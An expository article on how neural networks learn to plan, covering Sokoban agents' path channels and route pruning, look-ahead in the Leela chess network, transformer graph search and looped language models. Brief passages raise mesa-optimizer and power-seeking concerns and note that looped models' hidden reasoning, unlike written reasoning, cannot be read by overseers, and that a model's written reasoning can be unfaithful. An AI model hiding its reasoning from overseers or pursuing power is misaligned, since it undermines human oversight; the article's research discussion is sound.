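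Cycles tend to start when the plan is poor, and the plan then improves 60% faster than usual, as expected if the agent paces to gain time. But a poor plan also has more room to improve, and the comparison matched steps by time rather than plan quality. At these rates, six steps of pacing would gain about two points more than six ordinary steps, much less than the 17-point gap at the start. The distributions for the two kinds of step also overlap.

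### A corridor that blocks itself

Bush and colleagues show how individual plans change. In one of their levels, the shortest route for the upper-left box runs down through a corridor and then right to the central target. This route is unworkable because of where the agent must stand, even though it looks good based on the squares the box must cross. The agent pushes the box down from above, but must then get to its left to push it right, and the box fills the corridor, which is the only way there. The box would also cut off another box and target at the lower left.

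After the first tick, the probe decodes this impossible route through the corridor. Over the following ticks, within the first two environment steps, the plan changes to a longer route that avoids the corridor and can solve the level.

The timing is clearer in another example. For the first three ticks, the plan sends both the upper-left and the lower-left box to the same target, on the far left. The upper-left box can reach no other target, so sending the lower-left box there would make the level unsolvable. On the fourth and fifth ticks, the plan instead sends the lower-left box to a target at the top. By then the agent has already made its first move, which was due after the third tick. The correction is still useful because the hidden state carries the unfinished plan into the next step.

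Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. They chose the examples from levels they had designed to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often this happens. The arrows also can't show two routes that leave the same square in different directions, even if the hidden state contains both, because the probe gives only one answer per square.

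Their tests with altered levels are better evidence that the procedure is general. The network still drew routes from boxes to targets in levels with five or six boxes, although it had trained only on levels with four. When a wall appeared across a route mid-level, the network changed the route to go around it. It even planned routes in levels without the agent, where nothing could push the boxes. In some of those levels, though, it formed a plan and later lost it, and nobody has explained why.

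### Channels that store future moves

A probe shows what a network represents but not how the network produces it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the weights of FAR AI's network. Its hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each of the three layers, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square. The researchers inspected every channel and assigned a meaning to 75 of them.

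The path channels are the most important. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box on that square will be pushed right. The network therefore represents a route as a chain of neighbouring squares with high values, using up to four kinds of channel, one for each direction. Each square needs the same number of values however long the route is.

Some path channels are short-term and cover roughly the next ten steps, while others are long-term and cover moves from ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions. The direction for the second box stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves into a short-term one.

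Other channels turn the route into a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it and move down, so the network copies the "box down" route into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. It also plans the agent's walk to the box. Further channels pick out the move at the agent's current position and spread it over the whole grid, where the output layer reads it.

To check the labels, the researchers changed the values in each group of channels and tested whether they could make the agent take a different move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the earlier probe's 82.5% by the best-case measure. Editing the channels for the agent's steps worked in 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe.

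They also tested which channels carry the plan from one environment step to the next. They replaced part of the hidden state with the values it would have had if the network had started from nothing one step earlier, which removes older information but keeps whatever the network can recompute quickly. Replacing the 59 channels with path information lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while replacing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Replacing 37 randomly chosen path channels, to match the number, lowered it by 41.3%. The agent's ability to work on a plan over several moves thus depends mainly on the path channels.

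### Building and pruning a route

The network builds its routes from both ends. When a level appears, the weights that process the picture mark the first few squares in front of each box and the last few squares before each target. The recurrent weights then extend these pieces, with one set working forward from boxes and another backward from targets. These weights are convolutional kernels, small tables of weights that the network applies at every square, and some of them copy a high value to the next square in the same direction.

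Suppose a row has seven squares, with a box on the first and a target on the seventh. The box has to be pushed right from each of squares 1 to 6. If the network starts with marks on squares 1 and 6, one extension from each end adds squares 2 and 5, and another adds 3 and 4. The route is complete after two extensions, whereas working from the box alone would take five.

Other kernels turn a route by passing a value from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route usually continues straight until a wall, target or box stops it by adding negative values to the path channels.

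The same extension kernels can remove a route. If the end of a route has a negative value, the backward kernel spreads that value toward the beginning, just as it would spread a positive one. The table shows a simplified example in which a route leads from A through B and C to D, where an obstacle holds the value at −1. At each tick, A, B and C each take the average of their own value and the next square's value.

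| Tick | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.88 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.63 | −0.94 | −1 |

Suppose that another route leaves A in a different direction, with a value of 0.3. If the agent had to push the box after the third tick, it would still choose the blocked route, but from the fifth tick on it would choose the other one. The real kernels have different strengths and work in three layers at once, but the order of events is the same. The spread from a blocked end resembles the way the maze networks fill dead ends, except that this network also has to build the routes it prunes.

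The researchers tested the pruning by replacing the negative value with a positive one of the same size and checking whether the neighbouring square then kept its value. It did so 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels, possibly because negative values also serve other purposes there.

One of those purposes is to choose between directions. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so the strongest soon reduces the others to almost nothing. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. They demonstrated it in a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, one down and then right, the other right and then down. The hidden state contained both routes from early in the first environment step, but by the end of the second, the slightly stronger one had eliminated the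 other. When the researchers set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes remained.

The mechanism appeared about 19 million steps into training, less than 1% of the full run. Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of suppression.

### The dispute over "search"

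Bush and colleagues describe their network as searching in parallel from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that theirs does not search. Their definition of search requires competing plans, and although they saw plans change over time, they never found two plans for the same thing at the same time. A probe trained to find a value for each plan also failed to find one. They could not rule out a search that used an unfamiliar rule of thumb.

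The later work on the weights removes one of these objections, because it shows two routes for one box existing together and competing. It may also explain why the probe for values found nothing. The network doesn't seem to give each plan a separate score. Instead, whether a route survives depends on the strength of the numbers that represent it.

It is less clear what the ranking measures, but the network seems to favour whichever route connects to the target first and most strongly. The researchers built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and started the network with both drawn in the hidden state except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it kept the shorter one. In normal play the shorter route usually connects first, because routes grow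 at a limited speed. But the path channels don't represent length itself, even though the agent loses reward with every step.

This experiment comes close to settling the matter, since the network had two plans and altering how nearly complete they were changed the choice between them. It also shows that the choice doesn't follow the reward the agent would receive.

*Interpreting learned search* makes stronger claims in its first version than in its later one. The first version's full title refers to a transition model, which predicts what state each action leads to, and a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow. The text calls the path values only "analogous" to a value function, but it also answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether there are mesa-optimizers that act as agents, and it presents this network as one. The later version, which takes its title from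 the path channels, hedges on both terms and calls the algorithm planning-like.

The caution is justified for both. The extension kernels encode part of the game's rules, namely that a pushed box moves one square and stops at a wall. But the network treats each box separately, and the researchers found no representation of the whole level as it would look after a series of pushes. A conventional search program would update the position of every box before considering the next move. The path values resemble a value function in that they pass information about a bad ending back to the start of a route and help select another route, but they don't predict reward.

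The evidence that this network compares partial routes for a single box is now fairly strong, so it searches if that is enough to count as search. However, the difficult part of Sokoban is often choosing the order in which to move the boxes, and nobody has shown that the network compares different orders. The researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to leave one box and start on another. The network revised a plan that sent two boxes to one target, which shows that the routes affect each other, but repairing a conflict doesn't require comparing complete solutions.

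The disagreement is relevant to the concern about mesa-optimizers, which depends on what the system selects for. In this network, the observable criterion is a connection between a box and a target. This is narrower than an objective for the whole level, and the two can conflict, such as when a box has a clear route that would trap another box.

### Larger levels and long corridors

A procedure that repeats the same local rule should also work on larger levels. The DRC can't process them without modification, because its output layer only accepts a 10×10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that layer with a much smaller one that uses probes to read the next move at every square and then combines the results. The replacement matched the original layer's choice 77.9% of the time on medium levels. The researchers left the recurrent part of the network unchanged and tested it on levels that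 people had collected, allowing up to 1,000 steps per level.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides at most 10 squares | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side over 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides over 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the network solved had three to four times as much area and as many boxes as the training levels. It failed on most larger levels, but also on more than half of those of ordinary size, so size is only part of the difficulty. The new output layer also makes mistakes that the original would not.

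A simpler test isolates the effect of distance. Taufeeque and colleagues made levels that consist of one long zig-zag corridor, with only one obvious route. The network solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, no matter how many thinking steps it got.

More time doesn't help because the values in the path channels become weaker as a route gets longer, and beyond roughly 10 to 15 squares they are too weak to extend it further. Training never corrected this because boxes and targets in the training levels were never very far apart. If each extension kept, say, 85% of the value, a route would have 20% of its original strength after ten squares and 4% after twenty, and running the network for longer would only maintain the same faint values.

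The researchers tested this explanation by multiplying the weights that maintain and update the hidden state by 1.2. Without further training, the network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved a 40×40 level of another type, which requires the route to back out of a wrong turn. The unmodified network had solved that type only at 20×20. In the illustration, multiplying by 1.2 would raise the share kept at each extension from 85% to 102%, so the route would no longer fade. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 119%, and errors would grow along with the route. Something similar happened in the real network when the researchers tried 1.4 on the 40×40 level. The plan got stuck in a loop that the network could not prune, and values elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step.

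## Whether planning needs a loop: evidence from networks without one

The Sokoban agent builds and prunes its routes by applying the same weights over many ticks, but this doesn't show that a network needs a loop to plan. Feedforward networks also play strong chess, find paths through graphs and solve most Sokoban levels. Their output timing is extremely rigid because they must answer after one pass through a fixed stack of layers, and any planning they do has to happen within that pass.

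### The case for a loop, and the replies

NicholasKees and janus give a reason to be sceptical that transformers search. Information can only flow up through the layers, so the number of layers caps how many serial steps a transformer can take to make a prediction. It can't run a search that needs more steps, even if a very short program could describe that search.

Their other reason is that a network without a loop must relearn a routine for each use. If a search evaluates positions at 20 successive stages and one evaluation takes 50,000 weights, a feedforward network needs a million weights for what an RNN does with 50,000. The copy at stage 12 may also be useless until the 11 earlier copies work. The network needs separate copies only for routines it uses in sequence. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, and a convolutional network applies them to every square, so either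 can evaluate many options in parallel with one copy.

A feedforward network can fit a search of limited length into its layers. An RNN that stops after 20 ticks computes the same function as a feedforward network with 20 copies of the RNN's layers, which is how training unrolls it. A loop is therefore never strictly necessary when the deadline is fixed in advance, though the unrolled network may be too large to store or too hard to train.

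Width can also replace some depth. Four possible moves at each of three steps give 64 plans. A wide enough layer could evaluate them all at once, and six rounds of pairwise comparison would find the best. But this becomes impractical for longer plans, since ten steps give more than a million possibilities.

Training can also compress the results of search into a quick judgement, so a network that learns to copy a search program's moves may choose well without simulating anything. NicholasKees and janus write that a short search program could replace a book of memorised chess openings, but would take more computation than looking up the answer. A feedforward network has many weights and few serial steps, which should favour memorised answers over search.

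### What "planning" means without a loop

Researchers debated whether planning needs a loop in the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a post in which Joe Carlsmith (2021) collected expert reviews of his report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith had suggested that a feedforward network could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip. Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers, disagreed, citing the Go program AlphaGo, which combines a neural network with a tree search that simulates how the game might continue. He argued that the program plans when it uses the search, but that the network alone doesn't, because giving it more time on a move doesn't produce a better one.

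Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, replied that for all anyone knew, the network could be simulating continuations internally. He expected a large enough network to do so eventually, because the simplest circuit that scored well would work that way. Garfinkel doubted this. He accepted that one pass might contain something like a tree search, but thought it would need a huge number of layers, far more than eight. Another commenter thought Garfinkel was overestimating the number, since a tree search gets much of its benefit from the first few positions it examines, and added that a designer can repeat layers, although that reintroduces a loop.

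Carlsmith then separated two meanings of "planning". In his own, an agent plans if it runs something like simulations and they help determine its output in the right way. He took Garfinkel to also require that the simulations improve the agent's policy, so that it might do better on the same input next time. A feedforward network can't meet that condition, because nothing in it changes between inputs. Garfinkel's AlphaGo example suggests a weaker requirement, that a decision improves with more time. A recurrent network can meet this requirement even if its hidden state is reset after every decision, but a network with a fixed stack of layers can't.

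Carlsmith considered his own definition of planning the important one for his report, because an agent that simulates outcomes could notice that gaining power would serve its goals. He agreed that an agent that improves its own policy without new data poses further dangers. Under the stricter definitions, feedforward networks cannot plan by definition, so experiments can only test whether they plan in Carlsmith's sense.

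### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for future moves inside Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network with a tree search. They studied only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. This network treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one pass, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is still above 2600.

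To find positions where calculation matters, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve. Of the rest, they kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves, and the opponent makes the second.

For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its values for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the correct move became less likely, that square held information Leela needed.

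In layer 10, replacing the values at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a drop of 1.88 takes a probability of 50% down to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the largest effect at any other square averaged 0.55, which takes 50% down to 37%. The network's choice therefore depends unusually strongly on a square that matters for the player's next turn.

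An attention head in layer 12 seems to carry this information back to the present move. Attention heads copy information between squares, with a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. This head often copies from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

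Leela also relearned the same routines in different layers. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that follow a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's, spread fairly evenly over the layers. A looped network could have reused one set at every tick, but the duplication did not prevent look-ahead in a network of Leela's size.

A network can look ahead without searching. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues would ideally have found a search tree, but settled for showing that the network represents future moves and uses them. The experiments don't distinguish whether it starts from an attractive checkmate and prepares for it, or compares several first moves by what follows. They also show only that damaging the information about future moves spoils its choice of move. Jenner had no result in which an edit made the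 network follow a different plan, as edits to the Sokoban networks did.

He also described an unpublished trial on a few puzzles with two ways to begin a checkmate. Blocking either one left the network's evaluation high, while blocking both lowered it, as would be expected if a high evaluation required only one of them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later reported evidence that Leela considers several lines of play and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly from position to position.

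The selection of puzzles makes it hard to say how much Leela relies on look-ahead in ordinary play. The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5% of the original set, and some showed no effect. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this pattern. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and concludes that a network can look ahead and still play the move its learned priors favour.

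### Finding paths through graphs

The chess evidence shows that 15 layers are enough for some look-ahead, but not how far it could extend. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a task that let them control how far ahead the network had to look. The network receives a list of one-way links between points, along with a start and a goal, and must name the next point on a path to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, which is roughly the number of steps the network must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

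A transformer with six layers learned this almost perfectly for graphs of up to 41 points and lookaheads of up to 20. It did not follow paths one step at a time. Saparov and colleagues traced which internal operations affected the answer and found that the network stores, for each point, a set of points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets. In idealised form, if $R_k(v)$ is the set stored for point $v$ after $k$ merges, then

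$$R_{k+1}(v) = R_k(v) \cup \bigcup_{u \in R_k(v)} R_k(u)$$

If the network's set of nodes reachable from 1 includes 3, and its set for 3 includes 5, it can add 5 to the set for 1. When every set covers $r$ steps, one merge extends them all to $2r$. Starting from direct links, five merges cover 32 steps, more than this task requires. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same idea in a proof, splitting a path of up to $2r$ steps after the first $r$.

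This is the strongest version of the reply about parallel work. The network never lists the possible paths, whose number can grow exponentially with path length. It stores only which points connect, as 41 sets of 41 yes-or-no entries, or 1,681 bits. It also doesn't need to score complete plans, since any path to the goal counts as correct.

The training examples limited these networks more than depth did. When Saparov and colleagues drew links at random, most examples had a lookahead of one or two, and the trained network scored 93% at a lookahead of four but 26% at five. Another network, trained on lookaheads of up to 12, scored 96% at 14, 67% at 16 and about 50% from 17 on. Six layers are enough for these problems, because a network of the same size solved them after training on the full range of lookaheads.

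Larger graphs made the task harder to learn, and adding parameters didn't help. Writing out intermediate steps made the task easier, but the network still performed poorly on large graphs. Saparov and colleagues suggest looped transformers as one possible remedy.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, explain part of this difficulty. They prove that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine which points are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two connected points. Three layers can handle a diameter of 27. If most training graphs are within this limit, the network learns an exact, general method. Graphs beyond the limit push it toward a rule of thumb based on how many links each point has. When these graphs were removed from the training data,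 both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact method.

A fixed depth can therefore hurt a network even on problems it could have solved, because training on the hardest problems, which are unsolvable at that depth, can teach it a worse method for the others.

Success on a graph task doesn't always require path-finding. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. The suggested reason is that a few numbers can describe a point's place in a grid, allowing a simple comparison that isn't possible with separate chains. If every link in a grid leads right or up, for example, comparing two points' coordinates shows whether one can be reached from the other, without tracing a path.

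### Sokoban without a hidden state

The Sokoban experiments include a more direct comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet) the same way they trained their DRC(3,3). A ResNet is a feedforward network whose layers add their results to a running total. Theirs has 3.07 million weights, compared with 1.29 million for the DRC, and carries no information from one move to the next.

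| Training steps | Ordinary levels: ResNet | Ordinary levels: DRC | Medium levels: ResNet | Medium levels: DRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

The ResNet needed ten times as much training as the DRC to reach 95.4% on ordinary levels. At that point it scored 50.0% on medium levels, close to the DRC's earlier 47.9%. This suggests that much of the DRC's advantage comes from learning faster rather than from a special ability to solve levels that need planning. But when both networks scored 97.9% on ordinary levels, the DRC was seven percentage points ahead on medium ones. These figures come from one selected training run of each network, so small differences may be noise.

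Depth within a single move doesn't explain the gap, since the ResNet applies 27 convolutions in a row (nine blocks of three), while the DRC updates its recurrent layers nine times. But the DRC carries its state from one move to the next, and the ResNet starts again at each move. The DRC also has gates and shared weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

The ResNet's internal values still predict its future moves. A probe for the direction in which boxes will move had an F1 of 84.5%, similar to the DRC's, and could predict moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy. The probe used 1,024 numbers per square from all the layers together, compared with 192 in the DRC. Probes on single layers did worse, reaching 63.9% at best, and most of the improvement came in the first four layers. The information therefore appears to build up through the layers and to be spread across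 them.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the ResNet, like their recurrent agent, represents a plan, but they report no edits to that plan that change the ResNet's behaviour. Of their own two conditions, they have therefore shown prediction but not causation. Their other findings, about planning over time, don't apply to the ResNet. It recalculates everything at each step, so its plan doesn't improve from one step to the next. It also can't use thinking steps or gain anything by pacing.

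### Tracking a state that keeps changing

Sokoban shows the whole level at every move, so the ResNet needs no memory of earlier moves. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) argue that feedforward models have a deeper problem when they must track a changing situation themselves. Each new state depends on the previous state and the latest input, as in an RNN.

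In a transformer, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed for the current token or earlier ones. Each updated state is therefore at least one layer higher than the previous state. If a model has 40 layers and each performs one update, it cannot perform a 41st. Even before that limit, the lower layers that process the next token cannot use the latest state.

Repeating the layers for each token raises the limit on successive updates but doesn't remove it. Running the same 40 layers three times allows 120 updates, but not a 121st. Mozer and colleagues conclude that a model needs recurrence from one input step to the next, so that the result at the top of the stack can re-enter lower down. For an agent, this means that extra ticks per move can't replace a hidden state that persists between moves. Such recurrence prevents training from processing the whole sequence in parallel.

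Some kinds of update avoid this limit because a model can combine them before applying them. For instance, to check whether a string has an odd number of 1s, it can process both halves in parallel and then combine the answers. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is necessary and sufficient to recognize strings of length $n$ in a regular language. They note that the proof shows suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

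Mozer and colleagues' examples of failure are less convincing than their argument from structure. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 3 that was supposed to think of a number answered "lower" to a guess of 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number fits all three answers. But a version that reasons in text wrote down 42 as its number and still answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. The number was available in the text, so a lack of depth can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also acknowledge that newer models make some of these mistakes less often.

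### Where a loop is necessary and where it saves work

For planning problems of limited size, a loop mainly improves efficiency. The graph networks show that a few layers can cover many steps when every point has its own place in the network. This would not work if each point were a whole Sokoban position. A level with 40 open squares and four boxes has 91,390 arrangements of the boxes and 36 places for the player in each, or about 3.3 million positions. A network would need about 11 trillion bits to record which positions can be reached from each one. A Sokoban network has to follow selected sequences of pushes or rely on learned judgement instead.

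A loop helps here but isn't necessary. The ResNet solved nearly 98% of ordinary Sokoban levels without one, but it learned more slowly and did worse on medium levels. Ghugare and colleagues' box-moving agents beat a larger feedforward network despite having no memory between moves. Reusing weights therefore seems to make a repeated procedure easier to learn, even when the deadline is fixed.

An agent needs recurrence when it must track a situation of unlimited length whose updates can't be combined in advance, or when it must be able to spend more time on the same decision. But the loop can be outside the network. AlphaGo's tree search is a loop that programmers wrote around a network, and a language model that takes its own text as input also reuses its earlier results.

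## Language models with variable computation

A language model usually produces each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers, however hard the question is. It can still vary its total computation for an answer by writing more or less intermediate text before stopping, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass. A model can also repeat a block of layers on the hidden state before producing each token, as looped models do, but designers have to build this in.

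### Writing compared with looping

When a language model reasons in text, a loop outside the network runs the network once per token until the model produces an end token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for Gemma 3 1B is about 4,450 sequential operations per token in a text of about a thousand tokens, so a thousand tokens of reasoning allow at most about 4.4 million sequential operations.

Each written token can carry only a little information back into the network. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a written token can carry at most 16 bits from the top of the network back to the bottom. The state that the loop passes on has 5,280 numbers per token, or more than 84,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

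Their model has eight layers. Two read the input, four form the repeated block, and two produce the output. When the block runs 32 times, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. An ordinary eight-layer model would have to generate 17 tokens to run about as many layers (136).

Looping keeps the text short, but it doesn't automatically save memory. A transformer stores a set of values from every layer for every token, so that later tokens can use them. Writing 17 tokens with eight layers produces 136 sets. Writing one token with 32 loops produces 132 if the model keeps separate sets for each loop, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) warns that this growth makes many looped designs impractical where memory is limited. Geiping and colleagues avoided most of this growth by overwriting old sets. When they kept only four loops' worth, or 20 sets per token, the model scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a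 conversation test scored out of ten, compared with 5.63 when they kept every set.

The training signals also differ. Developers teach a model to reason in text by showing it worked examples or rewarding correct final answers. A looped model can learn from ordinary text, because training only has to score its prediction of the next token. But the text doesn't provide a correct hidden state for each loop, so the designer must decide which loops to score. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) scores only the last one, and other designs score them all.

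The largest difference for oversight is that people can read the 17 tokens but not the 32 hidden states. If a written plan fails and the model replaces it, people can read both plans. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable record, though. A version of Gemini wrote down 42 as its number and then answered as though it had another. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that looping gives a more reliable record, because their model's intermediate states agree more closely with its final output than written reasoning does. The model's output layer can predict the next token from the state after any loop, which gives a series of draft answers. These drafts could show when a model changed its answer, but not why.

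A looped model can combine the two methods by writing out its reasoning and looping before each token of it. The best mathematics results below come from models that do both.

### A random number of loops

For each token, Geiping and colleagues' model computes

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

$P$ encodes the text $x$ as $e$, $R$ is the repeated block, and $C$ turns the state after $r$ loops into probabilities for the next token. $R$ receives $e$ as input at every loop, as in Bansal and colleagues' maze networks with recall. The state starts as random numbers, which encourages the network to reach the same result from any starting point.

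Training draws $r$ at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws are below the average and a few are far above it. Backpropagation runs through only the last eight loops, so a long run takes no more memory than a short one.

In the first two large training runs, the model did not learn to use its loop. In the first, the hidden states of all the tokens in a text became the same. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and its predictions were no better after 32 loops than after one. A third run, with a lower learning rate and different scaling of the values inside the block, succeeded and continued for 800 billion tokens.

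The table shows the finished model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. SciQ contains mostly questions about scientific facts, ARC-Challenge contains harder school science questions, and HellaSwag requires the model to choose the sentence that best continues a passage.

| Loops | SciQ | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 24.1% | 29.3% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 23.0% | 36.1% |
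| 8 | 91.5% | 32.5% | 45.1% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 38.2% | 65.2% |

Recalling facts needed about eight loops, while harder questions continued to benefit up to 32. (Geiping and colleagues write that HellaSwag comes close to its peak at eight loops, which doesn't fit these figures.) The number of useful loops also depended on the input. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy rose until 8 to 12 loops with no worked examples in the prompt, until about 20 with one, and until 32 with 25 to 50.

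When the model wrote out its steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 34.8% of them with 32 loops and none with one loop. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin model that passes through the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the twin solved 1.8% of these problems and the looped model solved 9.0%. The looped model applied 132 layers and the twin applied eight, so the comparison shows that more computation with the same weights helps. It can't show whether a loop is better than 132 separate layers, or whether drawing the number of loops at random is better than fixing it.

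The stopping rule was added after training. The model stops when two successive loops give almost the same prediction (a KL divergence below 0.0005). It scored 5.56 on MT-Bench with this rule and 5.63 without it. On average, it ran 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. The number of loops therefore depends on how long the prediction keeps changing, which may not match how hard people find the question.

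The model normally starts each token with a fresh state. When Geiping and colleagues started the state from the previous token's final state instead, the model needed one or two fewer loops on average. This carried-over state is similar to the Sokoban agent's persistent hidden state, although the model was not trained to carry state between tokens.

### A learned exit

Zhu and colleagues' Ouro models learn when to stop looping. One has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the other has 2.6 billion in 48 layers, and both repeat the whole stack up to four times. After each loop, an exit gate gives the probability of stopping there if the model hasn't already stopped, as in PonderNet. The model stops once the accumulated probability reaches a threshold that the user sets. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the accumulated probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84. With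 a threshold of 0.5, the model stops after two loops, and with 0.9 it runs all four.

Training proceeds in two stages. In the first, the model and the gate learn together from the loss

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t \,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

where $p_t$ is the overall probability of stopping at loop $t$, $\ell_t$ is the prediction error there, and $H(p)$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Without the entropy term, the gate tends to settle on the last loop. Later loops make slightly better predictions, so the gate shifts probability to them. They then receive more of the training and improve further, which draws still more probability. PonderNet's prior favours early stopping, whereas this term favours no loop over another.

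In the second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the model and train only the gate, on whether the latest loop reduced the error. If it did so by $I$, the target probability of continuing is

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

An improvement of 0.05 gives a target probability of 0.90 for continuing. The rule counts a loop that makes the prediction worse as an improvement of zero, which gives a target of 0.44, so even a useless loop teaches the gate to stop with a probability of only 56%. The rule also uses only improvement that has already happened. A search whose partial results don't improve the prediction would therefore look like a stalled computation, and the gate would learn to cut it short.

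Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops, but the loss jumped and the gradients oscillated, so they reduced the number to four after three trillion tokens and kept it there for the rest of the 7.7 trillion.

With four loops, the smaller Ouro model matched or beat Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with almost three times as many parameters, on several tests of reasoning. It scored 82.4% against 59.6% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but did worse on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with 67.4% against 73.2%. Looping saves parameters but not computation here, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much work as one pass through more than five billion. The two models also learned from different data, so Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments isolate the effect of looping better. In those experiments, looping left the amount of stored knowledge at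 about two bits per parameter but made the models much better at combining facts.

Versions of Ouro that also write out their reasoning did well, but had mixed results against larger models. The 2.6-billion-parameter version scored below Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition (64.7% against 73.0%), and slightly above it on OlympiadBench (76.4% against 75.3%).

Reinforcement learning brought no further gain. The software that generates text quickly during such training is designed for every token to take the same path through the network, so it doesn't work with a variable number of loops. Zhu and colleagues tried generating text with all four loops and picking an earlier exit afterwards, but then the computation used in training didn't match the computation that had produced the text. When they fixed the number of loops at four, training ran normally but scores did not rise,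 possibly because the small models had little left to gain. The model still sometimes stopped early when they used it, and they don't know why.

### Small puzzle solvers

Two much smaller networks use loops to fill in whole puzzle grids. They aren't language models, but researchers have studied their stopping rules closely. Wang, Li and colleagues introduced the first, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), in a 2025 paper of the same name. It has 27 million parameters and two recurrent modules with four layers each. In the default schedule given by *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), one module updates four times per segment and the other twice, once after every second update of the first. These six updates make a segment 24 layers deep. The network can run up to 16 segments, for a total depth of 384 layers.

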